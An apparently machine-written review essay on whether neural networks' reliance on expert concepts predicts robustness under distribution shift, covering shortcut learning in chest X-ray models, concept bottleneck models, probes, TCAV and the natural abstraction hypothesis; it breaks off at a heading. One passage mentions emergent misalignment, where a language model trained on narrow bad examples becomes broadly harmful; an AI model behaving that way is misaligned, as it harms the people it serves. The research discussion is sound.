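# Does Reliance on Human-Recognizable Concepts Predict Robust Generalization?

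## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

A machine learning classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to inputs, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to an X-ray. Experts making such judgements usually rely on intermediate properties they can name and check, such as a cloudy patch in the lung, a bone spur at the knee, or a red wing on a bird. Researchers who study the inner workings of models call these properties concepts. A neural network may learn to use the same concepts as the experts, or it may do equally well on its training data by using cues that no expert would accept as reasons. Many researchers hope that a network that uses the experts' concepts will stay more accurate when the data change, and that checking its concepts could show in advance how much to trust it.

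### A classifier that moves hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

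Both scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient with pneumonia with one without it. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

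Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). The team therefore tried a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It scored 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH, so the rule correctly orders roughly 73% of pairs made up of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule gets half credit.

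The team trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which shows up in the corner of the image. To see whether the pneumonia network relied on such differences, the team drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because that set held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is well outside the margin of error.

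In an idealised version, two classifiers are equally accurate on images from the two training hospitals, but one relies on the lung and the other on the token. More testing on images from those hospitals will not distinguish them, but testing on images from a third hospital will. Finding out beforehand which classifier uses something a radiologist would recognise might also distinguish them.

### What can change between training and use

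The move to Indiana is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it, in effect, as P(X, Y | training) ≠ P(X, Y | use), where P is the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. This covers cases where only the mix of inputs changes and a given input should still get the same label, as well as cases where the relationship between inputs and labels also changes.

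Five kinds of shift matter here. The first is a new site, where the equipment, procedures and patients may all differ at once. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, report that a standard model for spotting tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on new slides from its training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from another hospital. The second is a new population, which can consist of people whom the training data already included in small numbers. For example, a model that flagged toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but 56.0% for the demographic group on which it did worst.

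In one kind of shift, the background changes but the object does not. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. A harsher test is a reversed confound, where the label is correlated with an irrelevant factor, such as hospital or sex, and the test set reverses that correlation, as it often does for confounded datasets. If pneumonia was associated with Mount Sinai in training and with NIH in the test, a classifier that relied on the hospital would do worse than guessing. The test set can also contain a new class, such as a bird species absent from training, for which the classifier has no correct label to choose. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift, and uses covariate shift for changes in background or sensor that don't affect the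 labels.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "concept shift" to mean any change in the relation between inputs and labels. This usage is unrelated to human-recognizable concepts such as bone spurs and red wings.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new data like the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a stated way. Koh and colleagues point out that the gap between them can misstate the harm done by a shift, because the OOD test set may be harder for any model. For example, one model finds heads of wheat in photographs and is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the American fields, the task there is harder even for a model trained on them. Koh and colleagues therefore keep the test set fixed and compare a model that had some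 training data from the test region with one that had none. The first had an accuracy of 63.3% and the second 49.6%. The tumour figures come from the cruder method, which uses two different sets of test slides. The team also chose datasets with large drops and left out others in which a real shift did little harm, so the collection is a poor guide to how much a typical shift lowers accuracy.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under the shift of interest. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes moved. At least three rules would have solved the training task: shape, position, and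 the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training data did not show that shape was the intended rule. A test that randomised only the sizes would detect reliance on pixel count but not on position, so anyone claiming that a network is robust has to specify the shift.

A dubious cue need not fail everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung could do well at several hospitals and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. A radiologist would object to this cue from the start, so a model can be accurate at new sites while agreeing poorly with experts.

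### Encoded, agreeing and relied on

One response to shortcuts is to build the experts' concepts into the model. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it, one function, g, turns the input x into a list of predicted concepts, and another, f, turns that list into a label. The output is f(g(x)), so the input affects the label only by way of the concept predictions. For knee X-rays, g predicts ten properties that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f converts them into a grade of arthritis. A user can overwrite one of the predictions and watch the grade change. (The predictions can also carry information beyond the concepts they stand for, a problem called leakage.)

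Most models have no such layer, so saying that a model "has" a concept can mean several things. It may mean that the model encodes the concept, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise.

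Concept agreement means that the model's version of a concept matches the expert's. A bottleneck could have a slot labelled "bone spur" whose values follow real spurs in most patients and scanner artefacts in the rest. Comparing the slot with radiologists' labels on new images measures the match, but the bottleneck paper notes in a footnote that if those images share the quirks of the training data, a model that learned a spurious correlation can still score well on its concepts. Agreement measured at one hospital therefore may not hold at another.

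A model relies on a concept to the degree that changing the concept inside the model changes its output. The direct test is an intervention, in which a researcher replaces an internal value and lets the rest of the model run. Encoding, meaning that the concept can be decoded from the model's activations, is a poor proxy for reliance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered grammatical properties such as tense about equally well whether or not the model's task required them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar work on brains, in which researchers could decode what a person was looking at from broad parts of the visual system, though only some of those parts predicted how the person categorised it. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain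 middle-layer activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

In chest X-ray models, an attribute can be easy to recover even when the model barely needs it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, recovered patients' sex from the activations of six models with an average AUROC of 0.942. Subtracting the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from sex lowered the AUROC for detecting chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, yet removing it lowered detection AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes they tested. A more flexible probe could still recover sex after the subtraction, so the result covers only linear use. Because they retrained the final classifier after each removal, the drop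 measures how much a classifier needs the attribute, which is close to, but not exactly, how much the original classifier used it.

A bottleneck model has to predict the label from the concept values, but f may still give no weight to a particular concept, such as bone spurs. Reliance on a concept also doesn't mean that the concept causes the disease. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, and a bottleneck model can still use it to predict arthritis effectively.

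### Three claims that need different evidence

The design claim is that building concepts into a model raises its OOD accuracy. Testing it requires models with the same data, network and training that differ only in their use of concepts. Koh and colleagues made their control by dropping the concept term from the bottleneck model's training objective. But concept labels are extra information, so a stricter control would also train on them, without having to base its answer only on predicted concepts. The team trained such a model on ordinary bird photographs, and it misclassified 16.2% of birds, against 17.5% for the plain network trained without concepts and 19.9% for the best bottleneck. Their test with changed backgrounds compares bottlenecks only with the plain network, so the test can't show how much of any difference comes from the labels and how much from the bottleneck. Matched comparisons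 matter because plausible ideas often fail them. On the WILDS datasets, for example, three training methods meant to improve robustness generally did no better than ordinary training, except on the toxic comments.

The prediction claim is that, across existing models, concept agreement measured before deployment predicts OOD accuracy. Testing this requires comparing many models rather than two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models by combining four findings, four demographic attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. ID and OOD performance were closely correlated across these models, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Concept agreement therefore has to predict OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy already predicts, which means that among models with equal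 ID accuracy, those that agree more with experts should perform better after the shift.

It should also do so on more than one task. Yang and colleagues' fairness results show that a correlation can change sign between tasks, although they did not measure agreement with experts. Fairness on the original data and fairness on outside data correlated at 0.98 for one pairing of finding and attribute and at −0.50 for another.

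An early study, *Understanding RL Vision*, came close to this design with fourteen models trained to play a video game on between 100 and 100,000 levels. All of them completed over 99% of their training levels. On unseen levels, success rose from about 63% for the models with the fewest training levels to about 99% for those with the most. The share of internal features that two researchers judged interpretable also rose, though less smoothly. But the variety of the training levels plausibly caused both increases, so the study cannot show that interpretable features independently predict generalization. The unseen levels also came from the same generator as the training levels, so the study tested generalization to new samples more than generalization under distribution shift. The paper describes its hypothesis about diversity and interpretability as "highly unproven".

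There are also ways to predict generalization without concepts. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) scramble the pixels of each X-ray, which destroys the anatomy, and train a new model on the scrambled images. Any score above 0.5 must come from something other than anatomy, so they subtract that excess from the ordinary model's score to estimate how it will perform on another hospital's data. For one large X-ray dataset, subtracting an excess of 0.13 from 0.85 gives an estimate of about 0.72, and the model's actual score at another hospital was 0.73. Across their datasets, the estimate was 0.04 too low on average, and the largest error was 0.18. If concept agreement predicts generalization less accurately than this method, it is hard to justify the experts' time.

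The warning claim, the most demanding, is that disagreement between a model's concepts and an expert's signals a particular failure while there is still time to act. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards, by inspecting images by hand, that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different makers and that one stored its images with inverted colours. A useful warning would have pointed to the scanners before the model went into use.

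Such a claim needs a hit rate, the share of failing models that the warning flags, and a false alarm rate, the share of sound models that it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 models will fail, and a check flags 8 of those 10 along with 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its hit rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%, but 9 of its 17 flags are wrong. An AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but anyone deciding whether to hold a model back has to pick a single threshold.

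The same demand applies to language models, which may fail by behaving in ways nobody has thought to test for. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gives the example of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. It treats repeated surprises of this kind as a sign that researchers forecast generalisation poorly. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate concept bottlenecks as falsifiable but not predictive, and give probes a "maybe" on prediction. These ratings are judgements from a position paper and are not based on a count of hits and false alarms.

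## Why might human concepts carry over to new data?

A robin has a red breast whether it is on a lawn or in the sky. A model that identifies robins by their red breasts should work in both settings, but one that learned to associate robins with sky will fail on the lawn. Koh and colleagues make this argument for concept bottlenecks. A model that uses only the concepts should keep its accuracy if the background changes but the relation between the concepts and the label does not.

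### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that two probabilities stay the same after the shift. The first is P(Y | C), the probability of the label Y given the true concept values C. The second is P(Ĉ | C), the probability that the model's concept detectors output the values Ĉ when the true values are C. If both stay the same, and the detectors' errors carry no extra information about the label once C is known, the model is as accurate as before on any given combination of concepts. Its average accuracy can still change if the mix of combinations changes, for example because a new hospital has more borderline cases.

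The relation between concepts and a label is most likely to hold on new data when experts define the label by those concepts. Radiologists use bone spurs and joint-space narrowing to assign the arthritis grade, so the relation should be similar at any hospital that uses the same grading scale. Swelling is less reliable. It may accompany arthritis in one clinic's patients and sports injuries in another's, in which case a model trained at the first clinic would make errors at the second even if it detected swelling perfectly.

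As for the detectors, Koh and colleagues point out that many bird species share a concept such as wing colour. If each species has its own background in the training photographs, a given wing colour still appears against many backgrounds, so the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. In their test with swapped backgrounds, bottlenecks made fewer errors than the plain network. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that variety also matters in theory, since what a learner can provably recover in the most general setting depends on how diverse the classes are. But networks seldom completely separate concepts from their surroundings. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), the degree of separation affects how well a probe trained in one context, such as red objects, works in another, such as blue ones.

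### What a shortcut costs

Suppose a concept detector gives the right label 85% of the time, both before and after a distribution shift. A shortcut matches the label 95% of the time in training and 5% of the time after the shift. A model that always uses the concept scores 85% both before and after the shift. A model that uses the shortcut in a random 30% of cases and the concept in the rest scores 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 95 = 88% before the shift and 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 5 = 61% after it. Picking the second model for its higher ID accuracy would gain 3 points before the shift and lose 24 after it.

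More generally, let a be the accuracy of the concept detector and p the share of cases in which the model follows the shortcut. ID accuracy is then (1 − p)a + 0.95p and OOD accuracy is (1 − p)a + 0.05p. A better detector raises both, but the gap between them stays at 0.90p. For example, if the detector is right 95% of the time and the model follows the shortcut in 30% of cases, accuracy is 95% ID and 68% OOD.

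This helps explain how shortcuts can be harmful even though ID and OOD accuracy rose together across the chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues trained. The two accuracies rise together if models differ mainly in how well they detect the relevant concepts (a), but OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises if they differ mainly in how often they follow the shortcut (p). Among models with equal ID accuracy, the one with the lowest p does best after the shift. Concept agreement is closer to a measure of a, so predicting OOD accuracy may also require a measure of reliance.

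A drop from 95% to 5% is severe. If the shortcut still matched the label 90% of the time at the new site, the model that sometimes used it would score 86.5% and beat the concept-only model. The shortcut lowers accuracy only when it is less reliable than the concept detector.

### Learning from fewer examples

Koh and colleagues also prove a result in favour of bottlenecks, though it concerns a different benefit. They compare a bottleneck with a standard model in a simple setting where every relation is linear and all noise is Gaussian. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows, the bottleneck's excess error divided by the standard model's is at most

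((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

Here k is the number of concepts, d the number of input dimensions, σ_C² the variance of the noise in the concepts, and σ_Y² the variance of the additional noise in the label. With k = 10, d = 1000, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error.

The standard model must estimate 1,000 weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck model must also relate 1,000 inputs to its concepts, but it learns this from the cleaner concept labels and then needs only 10 weights to predict the label from the concepts. Swapping the noise levels, so that σ_C² = 1 and σ_Y² = 0.1, raises the bound to 0.91 and removes most of the bottleneck's advantage.

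This result concerns learning from limited data. Training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and there is no shortcut that could stop working. In the example above, with 11,000 training examples, the exact formulas in the proof give excess errors of about 0.11 for the standard model and 0.011 for the bottleneck. With a million examples, both are close to zero. The proof also assumes that the input affects the label only through the listed concepts. On the knee X-rays, a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird photographs, the bottleneck saved little data.

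### Predictive features that people cannot see

A model restricted to human concepts may give up useful information. Some of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations exploit real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

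"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y coded as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it correlates with the label. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small alteration an adversary could make to each input. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse its correlation with the label through small alterations.

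To test whether such features are enough to learn from, the team picked a random class for each training photograph, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. To a person, the labels in the resulting training set seem random. Yet a new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

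In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. The features people could see in the photographs now consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy on the unaltered photographs was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

One objection is that the alterations may add faint traces of features that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that found this could account for only a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version. They also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. A rival account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, concludes from the work of Ilyas and colleagues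 that features people cannot recognise may still be real and useful for predicting natural data.

The experiment shows that a feature can be more than an accident of the training sample even if no expert recognises it. A low concept agreement score could therefore mean that a model uses a fragile shortcut, or that it uses a real pattern the experts have missed. Because the test photographs came from the same source as the original training data, the experiment does not show that the invisible features would still be predictive at a new hospital.

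### Gaps and confounds in the concept list

Experts' lists can also leave out properties that people can see. Koh and colleagues suggest making up for missing concepts with a side channel, a direct path from the input to the label. But the side channel may also carry information about the listed concepts. If it does, a radiologist who corrects the model's "bone spur" value will change only part of the effect that spurs have on the prediction.

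The labels can also be unreliable. Crowdworkers rather than bird experts labelled the bird photographs, and some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same values, which ignores differences between sexes and ages. For the knee X-rays, a single radiologist judged most of the concepts, so a model that agrees closely with those labels may have learned that radiologist's habits.

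Even a cue that everyone recognises can be a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, discuss a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information outside the image, so a model would have to use the ink to be as accurate as possible on those images. The ink would not help with patients no doctor had examined yet.

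### Several solutions to the same task

In the ink example, the training data favor the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, where a training procedure can produce many models that have equal ID accuracy but behave differently on other data, such as one that relies on the lung and another that relies on the metal token. Identically trained models should share the same fault if the data favor the wrong rule, but have different faults if the task is underspecified.

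To check, the team trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other arbitrary details. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. But average accuracy fell by 56 points, so choosing a better seed would recover only a small part of that drop.

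The seed also had a large effect on how much models relied on gender as a shortcut, even though they scored almost the same on the standard test. The team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Each version's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The team then tested whether each version rated a sentence about a profession as closer to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

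Underspecification means that a network may not learn the experts' concepts if other features fit the data equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains why training might favour a simpler solution. In one theory of Bayesian learning, each solution has a score of approximately nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ measures complexity. Learning favours the solution with the lowest score. If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one is favoured at any n. If the simpler one has a loss 0.01 higher but a complexity 10 lower, it is still favoured up to about 9,000 examples. Ordinary training may not follow this theory closely, but it could still favour a metal token in the corner of an X-ray over signs of pneumonia, because the token is plausibly a simpler cue.

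### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The strongest general reason to expect models to learn human concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It combines three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters for predicting distant parts of the world. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The second claim is that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and the third is that many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

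Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the convergence claim. Their theorem concerns two agents that make the same predictions about two observed things but may explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable must satisfy mediation, meaning that the two things are independent given the variable, and redundancy, meaning that either thing alone is enough to work out the variable. Temperature meets both conditions for two separated parts of a gas in equilibrium. Both parts reveal the temperature, and the other agent's variable must account for everything they have in common, so it must contain the temperature. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. But many systems have no such variable, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that models with identical predictions can have very different internal structures.

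Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, found the evidence from neural networks mixed. Different image networks often learn similar features, but networks trained on the same mathematical task have learned different representations, even with the same design and order of examples. Chan and colleagues also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of each gives some information about the position of the other. Describing the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles can remove this redundancy. The 2025 theorem does not solve the problem, because it assumes that the two agents agree on how to divide up what they observe. Chan and colleagues also noted that nobody had run a major empirical test nearly two years into the project.

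Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that learners converge on the same concepts only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. In his example, two agents colour the squares of a small grid. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it benefits from a concept of "top half". The other earns points for a black centre and a white rim, so it doesn't need that concept. Wentworth replied in a comment that it would count against the hypothesis if learners with different goals failed to converge, but only if those learners had fairly general abilities. Narrower learners may use only some of the natural concepts, so the hypothesis predicts less about a network trained only to detect pneumonia than about a large general-purpose model.

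Some human concepts may also be more natural than others. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader suggested that the concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, while "justice" also depends on human instincts and history. By the same reasoning, a model might find bone spurs without help but need examples to learn how radiologists separate two grades of arthritis.

Even if the hypothesis is true, shortcuts can also be natural abstractions. Grass, for example, is as natural a concept as a cow. Similarly, a scanner's settings can affect every part of an X-ray, so many separate patches of the image may each be enough to identify the hospital it came from. This is the kind of redundancy the theorem requires. A network could therefore learn both "pneumonia" and "Mount Sinai" as people understand them and still base its diagnosis on the hospital.

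## How is agreement with human concepts measured?

A measure of agreement may or may not reveal that a network bases its diagnosis on the hospital, depending on what it compares. Some compare a model's concepts with experts' labels, others show only that its activations contain a concept, and a few come close to testing whether the model uses the concept.

### Concept accuracy

If a model outputs concepts, as a bottleneck does, researchers can measure its concept accuracy directly by comparing those outputs with experts' labels on new inputs and averaging over the concepts. Koh and colleagues found an average concept error of about 0.53 for their bottlenecks on the knee X-rays. This is a root mean squared error, with each concept rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicted each concept's average would score about 1. Squaring 0.53 gives 0.28, so the bottlenecks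 left about 28% of the variation in the labels unexplained.

On the bird photographs, the bottlenecks got about 3% of the attributes wrong. That low error rate can mislead because about 90% of the attributes were absent, so a model that always predicted "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The F1 score corrects for this by combining precision, the share of attributes predicted to be present that really are, with recall, the share of attributes really present that the model detects. A model that always predicts "absent" has an F1 score of 0, while the bottlenecks scored 0.92.

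The labels also need checking. Radiologists assessed bone spurs and hardened bone only in patients who had reached arthritis grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset's users set these concepts to zero for everyone else, so the measured agreement is partly agreement with the assumption that those patients had neither.

Concept accuracy also doesn't measure f, the part of the bottleneck that turns concepts into a label. Koh and colleagues compared versions that shared a concept predictor but used either a small neural network or a linear formula for f. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones improved the grades more when f was the neural network, although the concept errors were identical.

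### Linear probes

An ordinary network has no concept outputs to check, so researchers use probes instead. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen so that the total follows the concept as closely as possible. Koh and colleagues trained probes at several depths of a standard network that had learned only to predict arthritis grades. The best probe had a concept error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottlenecks, and so left about 46% of the variation unexplained. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the labels, against 0.84. (A footnote in the paper puts the bottlenecks at 0.87 or more, but 0.84 fits their error better.)

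On the bird photographs, the probe had an error of 9% and an F1 score of 0.77. Always answering "absent" would have given an error almost as low, but the F1 score shows that the probe found many of the attributes.

The bottlenecks had an advantage in this comparison because their networks were trained on the concept labels, while a probe can only reweight features the network has already learned. The standard network might also encode bone spurs in a way that no weighted sum can recover. Koh and colleagues describe an accurate probe as necessary but not sufficient for explaining a model through its concepts, since a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the concept affects the model's answer.

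A probe can even find a concept that the network had no chance to learn. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin cancer classifier on images without a particular artefact, an imitation microscope lens. They then tested it on images after adding the lens to some of those showing melanoma. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the lens rose to 12% of the total for 18 candidate concepts and classes. The classifier could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. But when the two nearly always appear together, a probe can predict the lens from activations that respond to melanoma.

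### Testing with concept activation vectors

A test comes closer to measuring reliance if it includes the layers between the concept and the answer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a test, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

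The analyst then takes photographs of zebras and computes how the "zebra" score would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along v. For a photograph x with activations a, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where h is the function that the remaining layers compute and ∇h(a) lists how fast the zebra score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

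Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), the sensitivities are 2.0, 0.2, 0.7 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Dividing every gradient by 1,000 would leave it at 0.75, because only the signs count. A high TCAV score means stripes consistently raise the zebra score, but the effect could be tiny.

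If the later layers ignored the stripe direction, the sensitivity would be zero, however well a probe could detect stripes. This is the sense in which TCAV is closer to reliance. It is still a local test, because a derivative describes a very small change and may not predict what would happen if the stripes disappeared. (Interchange interventions, which copy activations from one input into the processing of another, make a full-sized change.)

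Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test ruled out "dotted" as a concept for zebras despite its high score.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also checked TCAV against a known answer. It trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions of varying reliability, then tested them without captions. A network that relied on the captions should lose accuracy in this test. The networks still recognised cabs, and TCAV gave the image a high score for cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image both rose as the training captions became less reliable. This is good evidence for TCAV in a simple setting, where the picture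 and the caption are easy to separate.

In a medical example, a model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The disagreement with doctors matched a real fault here, but one case isn't enough to tell how often such disagreements are false alarms.

### When the concept direction is wrong

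TCAV relies on v representing the intended concept, but v also depends on which photographs the analyst uses to compute it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, using a different image collection for each vector. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With two such vectors for "chair", the sensitivity could easily be positive for one and negative for the other.

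One likely reason is that the collections show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training data. Doing so makes the measurement more trustworthy for familiar inputs, but it doesn't show whether the same direction would still represent the concept after a distribution shift.

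Correlated concepts cause a second problem. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect striped triangles in artificial images of coloured shapes. When every colour was equally common among triangles and other shapes, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score. The network still recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used the colour. But a network could give red some weight without making errors, so this evidence is only suggestive.

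The score also depends on the choice of layer. In the same artificial images, the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Nicolson and colleagues found that, for 14% of the concept-class pairs they tested on real photographs and 23% of those on artificial images, at most three quarters of the layers gave the same direction of influence.

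Their melanoma example is the most worrying for comparing models with experts. With random images as the contrast, vectors for dermatologists' concepts classified only 50–65% of test images correctly. With images in which an expert had marked the concept as absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but vectors for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, became more similar to each other than to those for most other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores. Vectors for possible shortcuts, such as rulers and dark corners, reached 80–90%, so the method was better here at finding shortcuts than the experts' concepts.

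Rane and colleagues try to handle correlated concepts by measuring them all at once. Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the label. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the variation they share to the stronger one. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the unseen microscope lens.

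Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex, while probes also pointed to several health measures. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result. However, ICON can miss concepts that a layer encodes nonlinearly, and it can't identify a shortcut that is missing from the list of concepts. The team therefore recommends following it with other tests, such as measuring OOD accuracy.

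### Comparing similarities and errors

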